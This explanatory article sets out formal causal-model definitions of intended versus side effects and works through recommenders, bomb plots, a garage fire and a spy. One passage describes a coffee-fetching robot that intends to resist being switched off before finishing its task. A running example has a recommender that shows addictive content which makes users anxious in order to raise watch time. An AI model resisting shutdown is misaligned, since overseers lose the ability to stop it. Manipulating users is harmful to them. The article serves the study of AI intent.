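# Formal definitions of intended effects in causal models of AI agents

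## Aimed and incidental effects, and the causal models used to tell them apart

Almost every action has more than one effect, and usually only some of those effects explain why the agent acted. Formal definitions of intended effects are meant to identify these by calculation from a causal model of the agent's situation. Researchers first used such definitions to account for human moral judgement. They now also apply them to AI systems, because the usual definitions of lying, manipulation and blame all refer to intention. Many AI researchers have preferred to avoid the word "intention". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mentions a definition of lying for language models by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, who left out intent because nobody had clearly defined it for such models.

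A recommender system picks the next video for a user, and its operator might score it by how long users watch. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that content that leaves a user angry, anxious, misinformed or addicted can score well on this measure merely because it holds attention. Suppose the system shows someone a video that keeps her watching and also makes her anxious. Her watching raises the score, but her anxiety does not affect it. If the system chose the video because she would watch, her watching is an aimed effect, meaning that it is part of the reason for the choice. Her anxiety is an incidental effect, or side effect, which the choice causes but which is not part of the reason for it.

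Causal influence does not distinguish aimed effects from incidental ones. Had the system shown the viewer something dull, she would have stopped watching and stayed calm. An experimenter who assigned videos at random would find that they influence both viewing time and anxiety, perhaps equally, but could not tell from this which effect the system was aiming for. Foresight does not distinguish them either, since a good enough system could predict both effects with the same confidence.

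Moral philosophers used this distinction long before anyone applied it to software. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as he intends to save his own life and not to kill.

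The entry's best-known illustration is a pair of bomber pilots who are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. One wants the deaths because they will weaken the enemy's resolve. The other wants to destroy a military target and knows that civilians will die. The path from bomb to death can be the same in both cases. The formal definitions use this distinction between intended effects and side effects, but not the doctrine's moral rule, which permits a harmful side effect only if the good achieved is proportionate.

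### The intention with which an agent acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three uses of "intention": intention for the future (someone intends to finish an article by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (she is typing in order to write the introduction), and intentional action (she is typing intentionally). The formal work concerns only the second, which Ward and colleagues define.

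The difference between intending an effect and causing it intentionally matters most here, because an agent can cause the disputed effects intentionally without intending them. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man earns his pay by pumping water into the cistern of a house. He finds out that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired their harm. The intention with which he pumped does not include poisoning them.

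Plans for the future are excluded for another reason. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet whose effects could be sorted. Donald Davidson's early theory of action, which the formal definitions most resemble, neglected such intentions, as he later conceded. It explained the intention with which a person acts by a "primary reason", which pairs a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. In the causal models, a utility function corresponds to the attitude, and the equations and probabilities correspond to the belief. Leaving out future plans does little harm when sorting the effects of an output that a system has already produced.

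The philosophical term "intentionality" can also be confused with intention in the sense of aiming at an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes it as the power of mental states to be about things. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the rain but does not aim at anything. The definitions covered here do not settle the separate dispute over whether an AI system's internal states are about anything.

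### Intention as commitment

AI research had formal theories of intention well before the causal ones. The standard reference is Cohen and Levesque (1990), *Intention is choice with commitment*, which analyses intention as a goal that the agent will not lightly give up. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) sets out the central definition. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it has chosen a future in which *p* comes true later, believes that *p* is not true yet, and will keep that choice at least until it believes that *p* has come true or never will. An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do so. The theory's primitives are belief, which corresponds to the set of courses of events the agent thinks possible, and choice, which corresponds to the subset it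 has chosen.

One of Cohen and Levesque's aims was a theory in which an agent does not intend every side effect it foresees, and they used their rules for dropping goals to achieve this. Creel and colleagues note that part of the side-effect problem remains, both in that theory and in their own revision of it.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics developed around this work. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) goes further and makes intention a primitive, on a par with belief and goal. In its example of a side effect, a dental patient believes that pain inevitably accompanies a filling, but intends only the filling. In the logic, an agent intends whatever holds in all of its "intention worlds", the courses of events that it has committed to realising. Each world that the patient believes possible must have a counterpart among the intention worlds,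 but there may be additional intention worlds. If even one of these contains a filling without pain, the patient does not intend the pain.

This allows the right verdict but does not derive it. Whoever builds the model decides whether to include the painless world, and so must already know what the patient intends. That is tolerable for a program built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, because its designer can look up the intention, but a neural network that has learned from data contains no explicit record of one. Ward and colleagues object more generally that BDI frameworks and epistemic logics usually take intention as given and are hard to combine with statistical learning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add that Cohen and Levesque's framework cannot represent an agent's utility or express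 counterfactuals.

Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that classical decision theorists questioned whether an account of rational agents needs all three attitudes of belief, desire and intention. The causal definitions start with only two, what the agent believes about causes and what it values. A researcher derives the agent's intentions from these by fixing an outcome and asking whether the agent would still have reason to act as it did.

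### A recommender in equations

A causal model consists of variables and equations. The exogenous, or background, variables take their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A setting is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it a "context"). The models here contain no loops, so given a setting and the agent's behaviour, solving the equations in order gives a single value for every variable.

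Ward and colleagues illustrate the machinery with a recommender of their own, to which the version below adds a variable for the user's mood.

- *X*, the user's preference, is comedy or drama. It copies a background variable that takes each value with probability 0.5.
- *D*, the recommendation, is comedy, drama or addictive. The system observes *X* before choosing it.
- *H* is "watch" if *D* = *X* or *D* = addictive, and "not watch" otherwise.
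- *A*, the added variable, is "anxious" if *D* = addictive, and "calm" otherwise.
- *U*, the system's utility, is 1 if *H* = watch, and 0 otherwise.

The model's graph has arrows from *X* to *D* and *H*, from *D* to *H* and *A*, and from *H* to *U*. The arrow into *D* is an information link, which means the agent knows *X* when it decides. In the setting where the user prefers comedy, the equations give these results.

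| Recommendation | User watches | User anxious | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| comedy | yes | no | 1 |
| drama | no | no | 0 |
| addictive | yes | yes | 1 |

*D* is a decision variable, so the model contains no equation for it until the agent supplies one by adopting a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A policy's expected utility is its average utility across settings, weighted by each setting's probability. Always recommending drama succeeds in one of the two settings, so its expected utility is 0.5. Matching the user's preference and always showing addictive content both succeed in both settings, so each has an expected utility of 1. Both policies are therefore optimal, even though matching preferences leaves every user calm and showing addictive content makes every user anxious.

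An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the rest unchanged. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value, but an intervention can also give the variable a new equation. Ward and colleagues model a user who is not tempted by addictive content by changing the equation for *H* so that she watches only if *D* = *X*. After this change, the preference-matching policy still scores 1, and the addictive policy's score falls to 0.

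A counterfactual is an intervention applied to a particular case. Suppose the user prefers comedy and the system has shown her addictive content. We can find out what would have happened had it shown drama by keeping the setting the same, fixing *D* to drama and solving the equations again. She then does not watch and is calm, so both effects vanish together, as they did in the informal version of the case.

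Interventions further down the graph reveal more. If *A* is pinned to calm, the addictive policy still scores 1, because neither *H* nor *U* depends on mood. In a second model, addictive content holds people only by making them anxious, so the equation for *H* becomes "watch if *D* = *X* or *A* = anxious". The table stays the same, and so do the results of any experiment that varies only the recommendations. But with *A* pinned to calm, the addictive policy now scores 0. The anxiety is a means to the watching in this model, and a system that understood this and chose the video accordingly would be aiming at the anxiety too. Telling a means from a side effect therefore requires knowing the equations between the effects, as well as what the output does to each of them.

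A model of this kind, called a structural causal influence model, consists of a loop-free graph whose ordinary variables are chance, decision or utility variables, an equation for each ordinary variable except the decisions, and a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another. Ward and colleagues allow only one decision, but it can be the choice of a whole policy for a long task, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

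The format combines two older ones, influence diagrams and structural causal models. Influence diagrams, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in 2015, also have chance, decision and utility nodes, but they usually attach probabilities to the nodes instead of equations. Structural causal models have the equations but no special nodes for decisions or utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use structural causal models. They single out one variable as the action and keep the utility function outside the model, as a score for each complete assignment of values to the ordinary variables.

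### Actual cause

Actual causation is a finer notion than bare influence, and might seem better at telling aimed effects from incidental ones. An actual cause is an event that made a difference to an outcome in one particular case, as when a patient's aspirin ended a headache. Defining it as an event without which the outcome would not have happened fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready and would have thrown and shattered it if she had not. Suzy's throw surely caused the shattering, even though the bottle would have shattered without it.

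The definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adopt has three conditions. Both the cause and the outcome must have happened. Some change to the cause must remove the outcome, and other variables may be held at their actual values when testing this. Finally, the cause must contain no unnecessary parts, so if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a cause. In Suzy's case the equations are *BT* = 1 − *ST* (Billy throws exactly if Suzy does not) and *BS* = *ST* or *BT* (the bottle shatters if either throws). Setting *ST* to 0 makes *BT* equal 1, and the bottle still shatters. But if *BT* is held at 0, its actual value, setting *ST* to 0 leaves the bottle whole, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause.

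Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about the right definition of causation. In the variant that Beckers (2025) discusses in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks, and Suzy's arrives first. Beckers thinks the debate has focused too much on how to disregard the backup process, Billy's rock, and hardly at all on why it should be disregarded. The dispute has limited bearing on intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that another counterfactual definition of causation could replace theirs without affecting their other definitions.

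Actual causation does not separate the recommender's aimed effects from its incidental ones either. When a user who prefers comedy sees addictive content, that recommendation is an actual cause of both her watching and her anxiety, since recommending a drama would have prevented both. Actual causation is at most a condition that both kinds of effect meet. The difference between them must come from the agent's reasons, and so from its utility and beliefs.

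### The agent's beliefs and the world as it is

A causal model can represent either the world or an agent's beliefs about it. The mathematics is the same, but the two kinds of model can lead to different conclusions about what the agent intended, as an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, yet few people would say that he intended to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

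Ward and colleagues draw an objective graph and a subjective one, which represents Louis's beliefs. In the objective graph, the pedestrian and the uncle are the same man, so hitting the pedestrian leads directly to the outcome Louis values. Anyone who inferred his intention from this graph would mistake the accident for the murder he had planned. In the subjective graph, they are two different men and running over one does not affect the other, so the uncle's death cannot be a reason for hitting the pedestrian. People ordinarily take intentions to depend on beliefs and desires, so the subjective graph is the usual one for judging intent.

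Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict in a different way. They describe an agent by an "epistemic state", which consists of a set of causal models with their settings, a probability for each, and a utility function, so the agent can be unsure about the equations as well as the facts. Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle, and given that belief, not hitting him was the better choice. Running him over was therefore not an intended action, and the question of which of its effects he intended does not arise.

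The example combines two defects, ignorance and loss of control. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat loss of control separately, using Davidson's case of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment, and that an action counts as intended only if the agent could have done something else. But ignorance alone is enough to make the uncle's death unintended. If Louis had deliberately run the pedestrian down for blocking the road, still not knowing who he was, his uncle's death would not have been part of his reason.

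For blame, by contrast, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes replace the agent's own beliefs with the probabilities the agent ought to have had. They would do this for a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely, or a doctor who had not read the warnings that came with a drug.

In practice, it is hard to choose the right causal model for a trained system. Suppose that the second version of the recommender is the true one, and addictive videos keep people watching by making them anxious. If the system has learned only that certain videos keep people watching, and nothing inside it corresponds to mood, then its subjective model does not contain *A*. The anxiety is then incidental for the system, even though it is what keeps users watching. If the network does track mood and picks videos for their effect on it, the anxiety is an aim, even if the output is the same. Ward and colleagues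 acknowledge that the subjective causal model of a real AI system is hard to examine. They therefore use a model of the system's actual environment when they infer intentions from behaviour, which is safe only to the extent that the system's subjective model agrees with it.

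## The counterfactual test of Kleiman-Weiner and Halpern

People who hear about an action can often say what the agent was trying to achieve. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how they do this. The model starts from an influence diagram of the decision, in which the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. It then finds the best outcome the agent could foresee and discards any parts of it that made no difference to the choice.

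*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) takes a case from the Law Commission of England and Wales that can illustrate the steps of the test. The owner of a plane can either plant a bomb on it or go shopping. If he plants the bomb, the plane explodes, the insurer pays and everyone on board dies. Ashton assigns a utility of 100 to the payout, 1 to shopping and some negative number to the deaths. If that number is −10, planting the bomb has a utility of 90 and shopping has a utility of 1, so the owner plants the bomb.

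An outcome, written ζ, is a value for every node in the diagram. The best foreseen outcome *F* is the one with the largest product of utility and probability under the optimal policy:

*F* = the ζ that maximises *U*(ζ) × *P*(ζ | optimal policy)

If the bomb is certain to work, planting it can have only one outcome. If it explodes one time in fifty, planting it is still the better choice (0.02 × 90 = 1.8, against 1 for shopping). The best foreseen outcome is still the explosion with its payout and deaths, although a dud is 49 times as likely. *F* leaves out whatever the owner plans to do if the bomb is a dud. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose a single outcome because efficient planning programs similarly plan for the likely course of events and plan again if something else happens.

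Multiplying probability by utility can rank outcomes wrongly when utilities are negative. If the best available policy leads to a loss of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 5 with probability 0.1, the products are −0.9 and −0.5, so the larger and less likely loss counts as the "best" foreseen outcome. Adding 10 to every utility reverses the result, although this doesn't change what the agent should do.

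The counterfactual part of the test defines an intention as a minimal set of nodes, with the values they have in *F*, whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. Minimal means that removing only some of those nodes would not change the policy. The model includes a small utility penalty for departing from the default action, so an agent with no reason to act prefers not to. An intention can include decision nodes, and therefore actions that the agent has yet to take. This follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are partial plans that commit an agent to later steps.

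Ashton found the description of removing nodes ambiguous and replaced it with a procedure that goes through the nodes one at a time, from last to first. At each node, he rules out the foreseen value, keeps the other equations unchanged and solves the diagram again.

- *Payout.* If the insurer cannot pay, planting the bomb brings only the deaths (−10). The owner goes shopping instead, so he intended the payout.
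- *Deaths.* If the passengers cannot die, planting the bomb scores 100 and the owner still does it, so he did not intend the deaths.
- *Explosion.* If the plane cannot explode, the insurer does not pay and the owner goes shopping, so he intended the explosion as a means. The same goes for the presence of the bomb on the plane.
- *Planting the bomb.* For a decision node the criterion is whether ruling out the choice lowers the best utility available. Here it falls from 90 to 1, so the owner intended to plant the bomb.

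Testing one node at a time can miss intended outcomes. Ashton also considers an owner with two insurance policies, either of which would be reason enough to plant the bomb. Ruling out one payout still leaves him a reason to plant it, so a test of single outcomes finds that he intended neither. The 2015 definition can rule out both payouts together, which changes the optimal policy.

Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), revised the definition to fix nodes at their foreseen values instead of removing them. The test is now whether the owner would still act if the money were coming anyway, rather than whether he would act if it could not come. The two tests give the same answer when he has one insurance policy. But suppose he has two policies and needs only one payout to clear a debt, so a second payout is worth nothing to him. Ruling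 out one payout would not stop him, because the other would clear the debt, but guaranteeing one would. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, from the same year, also works by guaranteeing outcomes.

### Intending an action

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner moved the test from influence diagrams to structural causal models. They report that both versions give the same results in the standard examples, for essentially the same reasons. The agent's epistemic state includes the situations the agent considers possible, their probabilities before the agent acts, and the utilities. Each situation is a causal model with a setting. Doing action *a* in a situation produces exactly one world, a complete assignment of values to the ordinary variables. The expected utility of the action, EU(*a*), is the average of the utilities of these worlds, weighted by the probabilities of the situations.

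Their simplest definition concerns the action itself. An agent intended *a* if the agent did *a*, could have done something else, and had EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′) for every possible action *a*′. The requirement of an alternative, which settled the case of Davidson's climber, also rules out an epileptic seizure. Whether someone with a gun to his head intended his action depends on the model. He did not intend it if the model contains only the action the gunman demands, but he did intend it if the model also contains refusing and dying, and he prefers to live.

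This definition applies to something the agent has already done, whereas the definitions for outcomes depend only on what the agent believes and values before acting. An intended outcome therefore need not occur, which, as Ashton notes, agrees with legal systems that punish failed attempts.

### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a murder plot to show that an obvious test for intended outcomes can give the wrong answer. The test is whether the agent would still have acted if the action had no effect on the outcome. In the example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200, while Sibella's death makes no difference to him.

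The example does not specify the probability of jail. If it is 0.1 and the bomb is sure to kill both diners, planting it has an expected utility of 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would still plant it if it could not affect Sibella. The obvious test therefore gives the correct result that he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

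In another version, Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb still has an expected utility of 80. If Rufus is wearing a bomb-proof vest, the bomb would still kill Sibella, for an expected utility of 50 − 20 = 30, so Louis plants it. If instead Rufus is about to die of a heart attack, planting the bomb yields 80 and doing nothing yields 50, so Louis still plants it. The same reasoning applies to Sibella. By the obvious test, Louis intends neither death, although the two deaths are his whole reason for acting.

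The test fails here because either death alone would be worth the risk of jail to Louis. If the probability of jail were between 0.25 and 0.5, one death would not be worth the risk but two would, and the obvious test would correctly find that Louis intended both. In his thesis, Kleiman-Weiner argues that overlapping reasons are pervasive in human action, because people usually have several reasons for what they do. Overlapping causes, by contrast, often require a carefully constructed example.

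The solution is to guarantee several outcomes at once. Let *O* be the variable, or set of variables, in question. An agent who does *a* intends to affect *O* if there is a set *O*′ that contains *O* (and may be *O* itself) such that

EU(*a*) ≤ the maximum, over *a*′ in REF(*a*), of EU(*a*′ with *O*′ as under *a*)

and *O*′ is minimal.

The left side is the expected utility of the agent's action *a*. The right side is the expected utility of doing *a*′ instead, with the variables in *O*′ set in every situation to the values *a* would have given them. The other variables follow their equations. The reference set REF(*a*) contains the alternatives to *a* that the modeller wants to consider, and a different choice of set can change the verdict. When the inequality holds, an agent guaranteed the values *a* would give to *O*′ could do at least as well by choosing an alternative to *a*.

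Minimality means that the inequality fails for every proper subset of *O*′, including the empty set. Its failure for the empty set implies that *a* is strictly better than the alternatives when no outcome is guaranteed. The conditions on the other proper subsets prevent side effects from counting as intended merely because they accompany a real reason for the action.

In the bomb case, the only alternative is doing nothing. Planting the bomb scores 80 in both versions. The table shows the expected utility of doing nothing when certain deaths happen anyway.

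| Deaths that happen anyway | Only Rufus's death has value (100) | Each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| both | 100 | 100 |

When only Rufus's death has value, guaranteeing it gives 100, which is enough because it exceeds 80. The empty set gives 0, so the set containing only Rufus's death is minimal, and Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Sibella's death belongs to no minimal set, because it gives 0 by itself and the pair is not minimal when Rufus's death is enough alone. When each death is worth 50, only the two together are enough, so the pair is minimal and Louis intends to affect both. Jail is a side effect in both versions, because guaranteeing Louis the same risk of jail only makes doing nothing worse.

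Ashton restates the minimality condition so that it covers only the smaller sets that still contain *O*. If only Rufus's death has value and we test Sibella's, this version compares the pair with Sibella's death alone, which gives 0, but never with Rufus's death alone. The pair would therefore pass, and Sibella's death would wrongly count as part of Louis's intention.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework extends from single actions to strategies, so it applies to a recommender that shows every user addictive videos. This policy has an expected utility of 1. Suppose the alternative is to recommend drama to everyone, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Guaranteeing that users watch raises the alternative's expected utility to 1, so the recommender intends to affect whether they watch. If anxiety doesn't influence whether they watch, guaranteeing it leaves the alternative at 0.5, and the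 anxiety is a side effect. If anxiety is what keeps them watching, guaranteeing it raises the alternative to 1, and the recommender intends to affect their mood as well.

### Intending a particular value

An agent can intend to affect a variable and still get the opposite of what it wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor whose patient has lung cancer. The doctor believes that only removing part of the lung could save the patient. The doctor performs this dangerous operation, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to operate, and the operation caused the death.

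The doctor's intention also extends to the variable *O*, which records whether the patient is cured or dies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a cure has utility 100 and a death 0, that the effort of operating reduces utility by 1, and that the operation succeeds with probability 0.6. Operating then has expected utility 59, and not operating has 0. Now suppose that *O* is guaranteed to take the value it would have taken if the doctor had operated, even if the doctor doesn't operate. Not operating then has expected utility 60, which is better than operating, so the doctor intends to affect *O*. If this meant intending the value *O* actually took, a doctor whose operation failed would have intended the patient's death.

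A further definition picks out the value. An agent intends to bring about *O* = *o* by doing *a* if:

1. the agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a*;
2. the agent gives positive probability to some situation in which *a* leads to *O* = *o*;
3. among the values of *O* that the agent considers possible under *a*, none has a higher expected utility than *o*.

To check the last condition, we set *O* to each possible value in turn and average the utility over all situations. In the original formula, the action keeps whatever value each situation gives it. Ward and colleagues restate the definition for their own models and compute the averages using the agent's chosen policy. Under both versions, the average utility is higher if the patient is cured than if the patient dies, so the doctor intended to cure the patient, regardless of what happened afterwards.

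The probability of the value does not matter as long as it is above zero, so even unlikely results can count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their definition captures much of the ordinary use of "intends" when an action's results are certain or nearly so, but they think "hopes" is often the better word for less likely results. It sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient whose chance of complete remission is only 30 per cent.

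The 2015 definition can give a different result for the lottery because it weights utility by probability. If utility is measured in dollars, a one-in-ten-million chance of $5,000,000 counts for 0.5 and a one-in-ten chance of $10 counts for 1. The small prize would then be the better of the two foreseen outcomes, which does little to explain why people play the lottery.

Some of this is a question of vocabulary. Ashton points out that in law, an unlikely result can be just as intentional as a nearly certain one. Someone who fires at a distant victim and expects to miss still intends to hit. A more serious problem is that condition 3 accepts only the best value. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that the lottery player might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with a remission of ten years. They suggest that an account of hoping might include all reasonably good outcomes.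 Ashton calls the insistence on the best one "quite extreme". If a complete cure is possible, the definition treats a ten-year remission as unintended, just like the patient's death. Ward and colleagues add that the agent may be unable to influence whether the best value occurs.

### The cost of computing an intention

The time needed to decide whether an agent intended an action grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions. Deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is harder because the definition requires a set *O*′ such that every smaller set inside it fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ). A problem at this level is to decide whether some *x* passes a quick check against every *y*, and a complete problem is as hard as any at the level. Deciding whether an action is part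 of an actual cause is known to be complete for this level.

The test is easier to compute in practice, because an agent's utility usually depends on few outcomes. If *O*′ may contain at most *k* variables, the time needed is polynomial in the number of variables and actions, with degree *k*. A model with 30 variables has more than a billion sets of variables, but only 4,525 non-empty sets of three or fewer. However, the limit is an assumption about the agent, since a search that stops at three variables will miss the intentions of an agent who would give up the action only if four outcomes were guaranteed.

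### Utilities for impossible worlds, and perfect choice

The utility function must be defined for every world, including worlds that the agent knows cannot happen. To test whether the plane owner intended the payout, we imagine that he goes shopping and the insurer pays him even though the plane never exploded. Ashton asks whether the owner should receive the utility of the payout there. If he does, guaranteeing the payout raises the utility of shopping to 101, which exceeds the 90 for planting the bomb, so by this test he intends the payout.

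A modeller who thinks only about what can happen might instead give a payout without an explosion a utility of 0, as Ashton does in one variation. Guaranteeing the payout then leaves the utility of shopping at 1. Guaranteeing the explosion still raises it enough to meet the definition's condition, because the payout follows from the explosion through the usual equations. If a payout after an explosion is worth 100 however the explosion came about, shopping now has a utility of 100 + 1 − 10 = 91. The explosion is therefore a minimal set by itself, and no minimal set contains the payout. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition thus gives the absurd result that the owner intends to affect whether the plane explodes but not whether the insurer pays.

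Ashton also wonders whether the utility function implicitly contains causal information. In this variation it does, since the zero reflects that payouts depend on explosions, which the equations already state. He finds that influence diagrams handle utility more naturally, because they have separate utility nodes. A utility node that depends only on the payout has a value of 100 when there is a payout, whether or not the plane exploded.

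The test also requires knowing the agent's utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes considerable computation. To handle an observer's uncertainty, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start from a probability distribution over the agent's possible desires and norms. Their program samples from this distribution many times, builds an influence diagram from each sample and solves it. It keeps the sample if the solution is the action the agent took. The share of the kept samples in which the agent intends a harm is the probability that the agent intended it. This method needs a guess about which utility functions are likely instead of a known utility function, and that guess is easier to make for people, whose ordinary wants are familiar, than for a trained system.

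The definitions also assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and they can fail to recognise the intentions of an agent that falls even slightly short of this. By the definition, someone who deliberately takes the second-best option did not intend to take it. For outcomes, if some alternative in the reference set is at least as good as *a* with nothing guaranteed, the inequality holds for the empty set. No larger set is then minimal, so the agent intends to affect nothing. For example, a recommender that got a utility of 0.98 by showing addictive videos, when it could have got 1 by matching users' preferences, would not even intend to affect whether people watch. Leaving the better policy out of the reference set can restore that intention, but the modeller needs a reason to do so.

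Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner doubt that maximising expected utility is always the right rule. They propose working out what the definitions imply under other rules, such as maximin, which selects the action whose worst result is least bad. They also suggest using a set of probability measures instead of a single one.

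## Ward and colleagues' definition of intentionally causing an outcome

Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Ward and colleagues look for an agent's reasons by supposing that an outcome is guaranteed and asking whether some alternative would then serve the agent just as well. To find the intended value of a variable, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick the best value that the agent thinks possible, whereas Ward and colleagues ask in which settings the agent needed the outcome in order to have a reason to act. They build their definition in three steps, starting with a single outcome.

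### A garage fire and a donation

In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth -4, and he does not care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 6, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so Bob intended to collect the payout. If the car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

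By this test, an agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. If any one of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could switch to the alternative, which is the same plan without that step. The robot therefore intends every step, including staying switched on.

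The second version is needed for agents that act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and values the tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she does not care about. Suppose that each of the three benefits is worth 3 and the donation costs 5. No single benefit would be enough to make her give, but together they make giving worth 9 − 5 = 4. If one benefit were coming anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 3, which is still less than giving. Under the single-outcome test, Alice therefore intended none of the benefits.

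The second version guarantees a minimal set of outcomes together, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does, and counts every outcome in the set as intended. Any two of Alice's benefits are worth 6, which exceeds 4, but a single benefit is not enough. Each pair is minimal, so Alice intended both benefits in it. The newsletter belongs to no minimal set, because any set that passes the test with the newsletter also passes without it.

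Ward and colleagues introduce this step for agents who have no single sufficient reason, but the simpler test fails because the reasons overlap, as they did for Louis and his bomb. Any two benefits are reason enough, so Alice could do without the third. The second version also has the odd result that Alice intends each benefit and each pair of benefits but not all three together, because any set containing all three also contains a pair that is enough.

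### A spy who signals to submarines

Under the third step, whether an agent intentionally causes an outcome depends on the setting. For example, a spy in an enemy navy sends signals to its submarines and wants them to enter a minefield. The minefield may lie to the east or the west, and the spy knows which. Ward and colleagues want their definition to imply that the spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west in the others.

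The older definition, intention to bring about, cannot express this. Suppose the mines are in the east with probability 0.6 and in the west otherwise. If the submarines' course is fixed at "east" in every setting, they run into the mines 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if it is fixed at "west". "East" is therefore the best value, so only "east" is intended under the older definition, even though the spy signals "west" whenever the mines are there.

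In some settings the signal does not arrive, and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they then enter the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause it, because they would have gone there whatever the spy had signalled. If the signal arrives with probability 0.8 and reaching the mines is worth 1, signalling towards the mines is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and signalling away from them is worth 0.1. Signalling away is worth as much as signalling towards the mines only if the submarines are guaranteed to reach the mines in every setting where the signal arrives. The guarantee is not needed in the other settings, so a minimal set of settings leaves them out.

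### The formal definition

A contextual intervention formalizes the idea of guaranteeing an outcome in only some settings of the background variables. It replaces a variable's equation with a new one in a chosen set of settings and keeps the old equation in all others. The variable's value can then depend on any of the background variables, including those that belong to other variables, because the background variables determine whether the intervention applies.

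In Definition 6 of Ward and colleagues, the agent follows a policy π, and REF(π) is the reference set of policies it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables *O* in setting *e* if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that contains *O*, and each variable *V* in *Y* has a set of settings *w*(*V*). For every variable in *O*, this set of settings includes *e*.
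2. Some policy π′ in REF(π) satisfies EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with each *V* in *Y* as under π in the settings *w*(*V*)).
3. No proper subset of *Y*, or of any *w*(*V*), satisfies the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the expected utility of π, the policy the agent chose. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative policy when certain outcomes of π are guaranteed, in certain settings only. Requiring *Y* to be minimal excludes side effects such as the newsletter, and requiring the sets *w*(*V*) to be minimal excludes settings in which the outcome would have happened anyway. The causal model represents the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition for cases where nobody can inspect those beliefs.

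Their main example is the recommender, which gets an expected utility of 1 by showing everyone addictive content. The table gives the expected utility of two alternatives when watching is guaranteed in some settings.

| Watching guaranteed when the user prefers | Always show drama | Always show comedy |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| comedy | 1 | 0.5 |
| drama | 0.5 | 1 |
| either | 1 | 1 |

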